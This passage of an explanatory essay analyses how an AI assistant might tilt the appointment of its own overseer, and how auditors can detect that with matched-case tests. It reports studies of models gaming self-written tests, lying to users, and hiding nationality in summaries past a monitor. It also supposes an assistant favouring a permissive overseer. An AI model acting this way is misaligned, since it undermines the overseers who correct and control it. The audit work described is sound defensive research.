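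The company has to settle all this before the contest, as it does with the forecast for a path-specific objective.

By choosing this baseline, the company treats the shift from 0.50 to 0.55 as acceptable. Ben could fairly object that he had an even chance before the assistant started helping. The company could answer that withholding help also affects the result, perhaps by more, as with the launch that would leave Ana at 0.35. That answer is good for one contest but weaker if helping both candidates evenly favours the more permissive one in every contest, since permissive heads would accumulate while the penalty was zero each time.

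### The appointment rule

The committee might prefer a simpler test of whether it applied its published criteria correctly to the candidates' merits, wherever those merits came from. On this view, Ana's results count as merits. If she got them by using the assistant well, that may even be a qualification for overseeing it.

Philosophers call a similar ideal formal equality of opportunity, associated with the slogan "careers open to talents". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* gives the example of a communist society that awards party membership, and the privileges that go with it, by competitive examination. If the top scorer is the person best qualified for membership and receives the offer, the society satisfies formal equality. The ideal concerns how a selector treats the applicants, so a society can meet it while being unfree in many other ways.

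The rule is the easiest of the four baselines to compute, because the company has the criteria and the records. It also works well for judging conduct during the appointment. Forging a reference or inventing doubts about Ana's results leads the committee away from the rule, whereas reporting a forgery or raising accurate doubts helps it apply its criteria.

But the rule misses favouritism before the committee meets. When the assistant favours Ana's team, her record improves, and a committee that follows its criteria gives her the post more often. The change from the baseline is zero, so the assistant favours her team by 26 to 25 at any weight. The baseline would also change if the assistant helped draft the criteria, so the company would need to settle them first.

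A company could judge how the assistant divides its work by whether the help is even, and judge anything the assistant does for the committee by the appointment rule. The two standards differ in practice. For example, a summary that makes two unequal records look equal would be even in one sense but would still mislead the committee.

### What counts as even

"Even" has several meanings, and they imply different divisions of help when one team gains more from the same amount. In a simplified version, there are only two teams and 100 hours of assistance to divide. Each hour gains Ana's team 0.12 points and Ben's team 0.08, perhaps because Ben requires more human checks. Ana's chance starts at 0.50 and rises by 0.025 for each point by which her team's gain exceeds his team's.

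| Meaning of "even" | Hours for Ana's team and Ben's | Gain for Ana's team and Ben's | Total gain | Ana's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal hours | 50 and 50 | 6.0 and 4.0 | 10.0 | 0.55 |
| Equal quality | 45 and 55 | 5.4 and 4.4 | 9.8 | 0.525 |
| Equal access | 70 and 30 | 8.4 and 2.4 | 10.8 | 0.65 |
| Equal benefit | 40 and 60 | 4.8 and 4.8 | 9.6 | 0.50 |

Equal quality here means both teams bring the same number of jobs and the assistant finishes each job to the same standard, which takes longer for the jobs from Ben's team. Equal access means anyone may ask for the assistant's help. Ana's team asks for 70 hours and Ben's asks for 30.

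Equal access gets the most work done and shifts the chances of appointment the most. A manager who allows more kinds of work also benefits twice, by making more requests and getting more from each. A limit of 50 hours per team would lower Ana's chance to 0.59. But Ben's team would still ask for only 30 hours, so 20 hours would go unused and the total gain would fall to 8.4.

Equal benefit looks fairest to Ben and restores the original 0.50, but it requires the assistant to estimate how much each candidate is gaining and direct its effort towards whoever is behind. That comes close to steering the appointment on purpose, and it gives the assistant a reason to monitor the contest. Equal benefit also takes hours away from a team that would use them better. Equal hours and equal quality don't require estimating anyone's prospects, which is a strong practical argument for them.

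The company must also decide who is eligible. An assistant that helps everyone in the company equally still puts outside applicants at a disadvantage, because they may never have had its help. Many people also don't know they will be candidates until a post opens, and by then their records are largely complete.

### What public officials do

Civil servants serve whoever is in office, and good service can help a government stay in office. The rules for civil servants are useful evidence about which effects of this kind people have agreed to accept, although none of these rules were written with AI assistants in mind.

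The UK Government's *The Civil Service code* (2015) defines impartiality as "acting solely according to the merits of the case" and serving governments of different political persuasions equally well. Civil servants must not "unjustifiably" favour or discriminate against particular people or interests, which implies that they may favour someone for a good reason. They also must not frustrate a policy by declining to act on it once ministers have decided. A code that prohibited every effect on elections would be unworkable, since a successful policy often helps the government that introduced it.

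The *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, the law behind the code, requires civil servants to be objective and impartial, but it lets the code make one exception, for special advisers, the aides who serve a particular minister's objectives. A company could draw a similar line by keeping its shared assistant impartial and letting candidates use a separate tool to write their applications.

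Stricter rules apply close to an election. The UK Government's 2026 guidance requires officials to meet candidates' requests for information even-handedly. If a hospital allows campaign visits, it should offer every candidate the same facilities. Both rules provide equal access, but the guidance doesn't require anyone to check whether the candidates benefit equally. Essential business must continue during this period, and statisticians still publish figures on pre-announced dates. Public bodies applying the guidance should not be more cautious than its principles require.

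The Welsh Government uses a test of purpose. Its Cabinet commits to preventing the use of public resources for campaigning or for activities "designed primarily to influence the outcome of the election".

Australia's rules come closer to a test of effects. The caretaker period runs from the dissolution of the House of Representatives until the result is clear or a new government takes office. Ordinary administration continues during this period, but ministers avoid major decisions, contracts and appointments that could bind their successors. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Guidance on Caretaker Conventions*, the conventions also support practices that avoid using government resources in ways that "may advantage a particular political party".

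If an important post can't wait, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet suggests making an acting appointment, then a short-term one, and then consulting the Opposition about a permanent one. A company could take a similar approach when people dispute the assistant's part in a contest. The company should first check whether the assistant would do better under the acting head, because if so, the assistant could gain by causing a dispute.

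These rules mostly restrict purpose and partiality. A path-specific objective addresses purpose by removing the assistant's reason to influence the appointment, and the even-handed baseline addresses partiality. A company might need both, as the 11-point variant shows. The path-specific assistant passes a test of purpose there because it favours Ana's team for the sake of the work. Whether it passes a test of partiality depends on whether one extra point of work justifies raising her chance by 0.25. The civil service code alone might allow that, but the election guidance weighs against it because it treats candidates equally.

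Two differences limit the comparison. First, election rules cover short periods with definite dates. Special care began three weeks before the 2026 English local elections, and Australia has no "pre-caretaker period" before dissolution, apart from arrangements for consulting the Opposition. A candidate for head of oversight builds a record over years, so three weeks of strict evenness would leave most of the assistant's influence in place. Second, Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet says its conventions are neither legally binding nor "hard and fast rules", and expects officials to use judgment and common sense in each case. Designers who turn a baseline into a score have to settle many such cases in advance.

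### Harm compared with what?

Philosophers who study harm have the same trouble choosing a comparison. On the most widely accepted account, an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turn this into a measure, but they compare the action with a chosen default, which need not be inaction. The default might be a placebo when assessing a new drug, or standard clinical practice when assessing a negligent medical decision.

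Richens and colleagues begin with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, because half of those whom the first treatment doesn't help recover anyway. But the first treatment harms nobody, while half of the patients killed by the second, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without it. Richens and colleagues give an agent a weighted penalty for expected harm so that it prefers the first treatment.

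We can count harm to Ana and Ben in the same way, using the single random draw for the committee's leaning and counting one unit each time someone loses a post they would have had under the default. If the default is doing nothing, even help harms Ben in 5 cases out of 100, and favouring Ana's team harms him in 30. If the default is even help, favouring her team harms him in 25 cases, and doing nothing harms Ana in 5. The harms measured against even help are the deviations in the even-handed penalty. So Ben, who wants the first default, and Ana, who wants the second, disagree about what each of them was entitled to expect.

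Beckers and colleagues make entitlement explicit. In their definition, an event harms a person only if it leaves that person below a default level of wellbeing and an alternative would have caused a better outcome. In one of their examples, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but he had no reason to expect them, so Batman has merely failed to benefit him. In another, Batman doesn't tip a waiter. This seems to be harm in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip. The causal structure is the same in all these cases, so it can't determine the default. Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default, and they regard the room for disagreement as an advantage of their definition.

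The tipping and golf club examples support the even-handed baseline in a company where everyone already works with the assistant. Refusing to help Ana's team there would be like withholding a tip in America, which counts as harm because tipping is expected. During a small trial, when nobody yet relied on the assistant, refusing would be more like keeping the golf clubs instead of giving them away, which doesn't count as harm.

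But expectations can also entrench favouritism. Beckers and colleagues add a version in which Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and has received new clubs at the start of every season. The default is now that Robin gets the clubs, so Batman harms him by keeping them. By the same reasoning, if the assistant had favoured Ana's team for years, her team would have come to expect it, and switching to equal help for every team would count as harming her. The company therefore needs a reason other than habit for its choice of default.

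Beckers and colleagues object that under Richens and colleagues' definition, an agent who performs the default action never does harm. But a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare, severe reaction has surely harmed the patient, even if the prescription was right. When the default is even help, the definition likewise implies that the assistant never harms Ben by helping evenly, even in the 5 cases out of 100 where he loses the post because of it. A company could avoid this by using 0.55 to decide what the assistant loses points for, while still recording the shift from 0.50 as a loss to Ben.

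Whether an action counts as harm also depends on which alternatives are considered. Beckers and colleagues describe an autonomous car that steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary vehicle, injuring its driver, Bob. He would have been hurt much more severely if the car had done nothing. But Bob says the car could have alerted him, and that he would then have avoided both the fence and the vehicle. If he is right, including this third option makes the car's action a strict harm, meaning that the alternative would not have turned out worse for him. Similarly, a company could defend almost any help for Ana's team by comparing it with doing nothing for anyone. That defense may not hold if the alternatives include giving the same help to Ben's team.

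### When an action determines who will judge it

Once Ana is in the post, she may be the one who decides whether the assistant's help was acceptable. Derek Parfit studied a more extreme case, in which a choice determines who will later exist to complain about it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* traces the problem to how easily any of us might not have been born. If our parents had conceived a child at a slightly different time, it would very probably have been a different child. In Parfit's depletion case, a community uses up its natural resources, so people are slightly better off for two centuries, but after that the quality of life is much lower. Conserving the resources would have changed who met whom and when they had children, so the people living in the poorer future would never have been born. If their lives are worth living, depletion hasn't made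 any of them worse off. Many people believe that what is bad must be bad for someone, and on that view the community did nothing wrong, even though depletion seems clearly wrong.

One of the proposed solutions is to judge outcomes by how much wellbeing they contain, regardless of whose it is. For an oversight post, this would mean judging how well the work gets done, whoever does it. But someone would then have to rank the candidates, and the designers chose to protect the roster partly because they didn't trust themselves to specify that ranking.

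Other philosophers think the wrong lies in the agent's reasons, attitudes or intentions. This view is close to the Welsh test of purpose and has the same limitation for appointments, because by its standard the path-specific assistant in the 11-point variant does nothing wrong.

A third group argues that a choice can wrong or harm people without making them worse off. Similarly, someone working under Ana might have no complaint about her decisions and still feel wronged because the assistant helped choose their boss.

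The analogy with Parfit's case fails for Ben. In Parfit's case, the people who would have lived in the better future never exist, so the community making the choice cannot consult them. Ben exists whether or not he gets the post, and if he loses it because of the assistant's favouritism, he is worse off in an ordinary way. He has lost his authority over the assistant, but he can still complain to the board. The board also exists before and after the appointment, so it can choose a baseline before anyone knows who will benefit, and it can ask both candidates what they think of that baseline.

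Over a longer period, the two problems become more alike. Parfit asked how many of us could truly claim we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. After ten years with an AI assistant, few of a company's managers could claim they would hold the same posts without it. The person who would otherwise have become head of oversight might have left early in their career or never joined the company. This person exists, unlike the missing people in the depletion case, but neither they nor the company could find out who would have had the job.

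## Measuring and auditing the effect on appointments

If the company adopts even help as its baseline, it has to find out whether its assistant helps people evenly. The assistant in the earlier examples had a written objective that we could score by hand, but a deployed language-model agent has no such formula. Its behaviour comes from training on large amounts of text and then on many kinds of reward. Even its developer may not know how much present work it would give up for a more permissive overseer. An auditor can still draw the diagram of the organisation, but needs experiments to find out what the assistant does at the decision node.

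### Matched cases

The basic experiment changes a candidate's attitude to the assistant and keeps everything else the same. It has four steps:

1. List the assistant's decisions that touch the candidates or the people who choose between them. For Ana and Ben's company, these include dividing hours between teams, reviewing code, summarising candidates' files and drafting the job specification.
2. For each decision, write pairs of cases. In one version, a memo in the project folder shows that the team's leader wants to widen the assistant's permissions. In the other, the same leader wants to narrow them.
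3. Run the assistant on both versions, and compare the quality of its help, its assessments of the candidates and its recommendations. The graders should not know which version they are reading.
4. Use a simulated committee to estimate how any differences would affect the appointment.

Because the auditor sets the leader's attitude instead of observing it, a consistent difference between the versions must be an effect of the memo. But any edit to a memo can change a language model's output a little. So the auditor should also run pairs in which the memos differ on something irrelevant, such as whether the leader wants to move offices, and check that changing the attitude has a larger effect than changing the irrelevant detail.

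A consistent difference might only mean that the assistant does better work for people who speak well of AI. To test this, the auditor can rerun the same pairs with a note that the committee has already made its choice. If the permissive leader's team gets better help only while the post is open, the assistant is probably responding to the appointment. Measuring that contrast takes about twice as many cases in each group, and there are four groups instead of two.

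Matched cases can also miss a large effect. When favouring Ana's team is worth 11 points, the path-specific assistant favours her team because her permissions let the assistant complete more work there. A pair that holds the available work constant would show no difference. To measure the whole advantage that permissive leaders get, the auditor also needs pairs in which the permissive leader brings the extra tasks such leaders usually allow.

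### How many cases an audit needs

Two conventions determine the number of cases. A 5% two-sided test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference. Power of 80% means that the test detects a real difference of the stated size 80% of the time. If Ana's chance is p₁ under one treatment and p₂ under another, the number of cases needed for each treatment is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

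The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from 80% power. For a shift from 0.50 to 0.55, this gives 7.84 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,560.

| Comparison | Ana's chance | Cases for each treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing and helping evenly | 0.50 and 0.55 | 1,560 |
| Helping evenly and favouring Ana's team | 0.55 and 0.80 | 52 |
| Doing nothing and favouring Ana's team | 0.50 and 0.80 | 36 |

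Nobody could study the smallest shift using real appointments. The study would need 3,120 of them, which would take about 31 years if 100 companies each chose one head of oversight a year. The companies would also have to withhold the assistant from a random half of the contests. Studying the largest shift would take only 72 appointments, but half of the companies would have to let the assistant favour one candidate on purpose.

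A small audit that finds no effect is weak evidence that there is none. With 36 cases for each treatment, the chance of detecting a shift in Ana's win rate from 0.50 to 0.55 is only about 7%. Even if Ana won half the cases under both treatments, the 95% confidence interval would include shifts of up to 0.23 in either direction. Auditors should therefore report the interval as well as whether the result was significant.

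The quality of the assistant's help is easier to study than who gets the post. Suppose graders score each piece of work out of 10, the scores have a standard deviation of 2, and the auditor wants to detect a difference of half a point. With separate groups, the auditor would need about 250 cases in each. Matched pairs remove much of the variation between tasks, so if the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 1.5, about 71 pairs are enough.

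We need a model of the committee to convert that half point into a chance of appointment. Suppose half a point of quality adds 1 point to the committee's score for Ana, and the candidates are otherwise level. In the earlier model, her chance would rise to 0.54 with the erratic committee and to 0.69 with the consistent one. Error in measuring quality makes these chances uncertain too. With 71 pairs, the 95% interval for quality would run from about 0.15 to 0.85 points, so her chance with the consistent committee could be anywhere between 0.56 and 0.80. With 1,000 pairs, the range would narrow to between 0.66 and 0.72.

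More runs cannot correct a bad model of the committee. The company could check the model by asking experienced managers to choose between mock files, some based on even help and others on the help the assistant gave. It should also write many different scenarios, because 1,560 runs of the same ten scenarios would mainly show how the assistant behaves in those ten.

### When the assistant assesses candidates

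The closest published experiment to a matched-case audit is about job applications. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common. They had several models write a new opening summary for each résumé based on the rest of it. Each model then chose between its own summary and the original, which both described the same person.

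After adjusting for measurable features of the writing, Xu and colleagues found that the five larger models chose their own summaries over a person's by margins of 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o's margin of 82 points means it chose its own summary about 91% of the time and the person's about 9%. The three models they compared with human judges also tended to choose their own summaries when the judges preferred the person's.

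In simulated contests for four interview places, applicants who used the same model as the evaluator were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. Models preferred their own summaries less consistently when the alternative came from another model. GPT-4o, for example, preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own.

None of the applicants was a candidate to oversee the model, and the experiment didn't vary their attitudes to AI. It used models from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. But a similar bias could affect Ana and Ben even if nobody mentions permissions. If Ana, who likes the assistant, uses it to write her application and Ben writes his own, a committee that asks the same assistant to compare them may get a biased answer. An auditor can test this by preparing two versions of each candidate's application, one written with the assistant and one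 without.

The results are also a reason not to use the assistant's own model to grade the audit. Telling GPT-4o to ignore who wrote the summaries reduced its bias from 82 to 61 points. Adding the votes of two small models with little self-preference reduced the bias to 30 points, which is still enough to decide a close contest.

### Favouritism towards very few people

An assistant could treat almost everyone evenly and still favour a candidate. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users described problems such as drug use to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Only 2% of them would reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise this minority from descriptions of their character,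 and encouraged their harmful behaviour while giving the other users appropriate advice.

Williams and colleagues illustrated the targeting with two cases that differed only in the user's character traits. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language missed the problem. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original.

Averages would be even less informative for an appointment. If two of a company's 500 employees are candidates and everyone uses the assistant equally often, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 67% chance of including neither candidate. The auditor should therefore build cases around the candidates, the committee and the current overseers.

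The study used simulated users and conversations of one or two turns, and the susceptible users had no authority over the model. It shows that training can produce selective treatment, but not that a model would select people for their power over it or help them get appointed. Williams and colleagues note that paid annotators are harder to target individually because the model usually has no information about them. But an assistant with access to a company's email may be able to identify who wants to restrict it. The company could withhold such information when the task doesn't require it.

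Attempts to train the behaviour away had mixed results. In another setting, a chatbot learned to lie about failed bookings because users disliked error messages. When Williams and colleagues used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking. An auditor who finds that an assistant writes unfair summaries of Ben's work should therefore retest its other decisions after the developer fixes the summaries.

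### Training on approval, one step at a time

Developers may be able to weaken the causal path to the appointment during training, for example with the short-horizon method in *MONA*. Under this method, an agent gets credit for an action's later benefits only if an overseer judges the action useful at the time.

One of the paper's experiments partly resembles overseer selection, because the agent helps create the standard used to judge it. A language model writes test cases for a programming task, then writes code and earns a reward if the code passes those tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, and its code did badly on better tests it had not seen. With MONA, the model earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

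Another experiment shows why reading an assistant's output may not reveal favouritism. A model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while income minus expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing an English applicant less favourably than a Welsh one with identical finances. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost none. The researchers detected the encoding by changing only the nationality, which made the decisions worse. The decisions of a model trained with MONA did not depend on nationality.

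The protection disappeared when the researchers based approval on outcomes. They replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task, and the model went back to encoding nationality. A company using this method should therefore have people approve the assistant's work before they see its results. If they waited for the quarter's results, the assistant could again learn to prefer whatever improved them, including promoting a permissive manager.

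These experiments used two-step tasks and a small grid world, and none involved replacing the overseer. The method doesn't prevent harmful effects that take only one step, such as a misleading summary that decides the appointment on its own, or remove tendencies that a model has picked up elsewhere in training. In January 2025, the paper described the method as probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first, because the method can prevent an agent from learning good strategies that people don't understand.

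For appointments, the people who approve the work can also consider fairness. In the 11-point variant, an agent rewarded only for immediate work would still favour Ana's team, by 11 to 10. A manager could reverse this by deducting 2 points from that choice for partiality.

### What developers' written rules cover

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic published it in January 2026 and expects it to change (Fortune, 2026). In June 2026, its list of "broadly safe" behaviours had no item on who should hold an oversight post. Several items still apply to a contest like Ana and Ben's, although this use goes beyond what the text says.

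| What Anthropic asks of Claude | Conduct it would rule out | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Don't influence your own training without approval | Helping Ana to win because Ben would have the model retrained | Whether this covers good work that happens to help Ana |
| Influence your principals only by legitimate means | Inventing doubts about Ben for the committee | Whether improving one candidate's record counts as influence on the committee |
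| Don't secretly withhold effort | Doing poor work for Ben's team, or quietly helping Ana's team less to restore the odds | How to divide hours openly between the teams |
| Avoid side effects that your principals wouldn't approve | Possibly, favouring Ana's team for one extra point of work | Whether the present head, the committee or the board should decide |

The rule on side effects comes closest to addressing incidental influence. Applying it requires judging what the principals would accept, which would be much easier if the company published its baseline.

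Anthropic also says that if a group inside the company bypassed its official processes for training and overseeing Claude, the group would no longer have a legitimate claim to Claude's cooperation. This rule would cover a forged appointment at Anthropic better than any of the causal methods do. But Ana's appointment could follow every official process and still depend on the assistant's earlier work. Anthropic's guidance on power lists building better products as one fair way to gain it, which is roughly what her team would have done.

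OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI says it wants AI whose benefits and control are not concentrated in the hands of a few. That is an aim for society, so a designer would still have to turn it into instructions for dividing work between two rival managers. OpenAI also describes a commitment titled "No other objectives". A rule against unassigned goals would forbid an assistant to pursue Ana's appointment for its own sake, but the assistant could still favour her team while pursuing only its assigned tasks.

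Anthropic acknowledges that training may not fully achieve the intentions in its written rules. It asks Claude to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, but auditors can't assume that it does, even though their results depend on it. Building test cases from real past tasks makes them harder to recognise as tests. OpenAI has published the prompts it uses to test whether its models follow the Model Spec, and an auditor could add pairs of prompts that differ only in a candidate's attitude to the model.

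### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor should ask the company for four things, preferably before the contest begins:

- The causal diagram, with the name of whoever drew it and the evidence for its arrows. It should include clerical tasks such as drafting the job specification. For a language-model agent, the company should also describe what the training rewarded, over what period, and whether ratings from managers or candidates affected it.
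- The baseline and the reasons for choosing it. The company should record when it settled the baseline, what it meant by even help and whether both candidates had a chance to object. If it uses a path-specific objective, it should also supply the default action and show that its forecast of the roster doesn't depend on the assistant's work.
- The matched-case results, including every test that the company planned and not only those that worked. If it compares 20 kinds of output at the 5% level, it should expect about one false alarm even from an even-handed assistant. It should therefore name its main measure in advance. The results apply to one version of the model with one set of instructions and tools, so a major update requires new tests.
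- A list of the paths that nobody has tested, with an explanation for each. Likely examples are influence that builds up over several years, help from other copies of the same model, and the assistant's part in training its successor. Some effects belong on this list because experiments cannot identify them even in principle.

A company could answer every request honestly and still have little evidence. For example, it might have tested 40 pairs of code reviews but never examined how the assistant divides its time. The auditor should then say that the company has tested code reviews, but should not certify that the assistant has no effect on appointments.

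The audit can affect the appointment. If the auditor announces a week before the decision that the assistant favoured Ana's team, the committee may hold this against her even if she knew nothing about it. Reporting to the board early would reduce this risk, because there would still be time to give Ben's team comparable help or allow for the difference in the records. The report should go to people whose posts don't depend on the result. If it went only to the new head of oversight, that person would decide how to respond to a finding about their own appointment.
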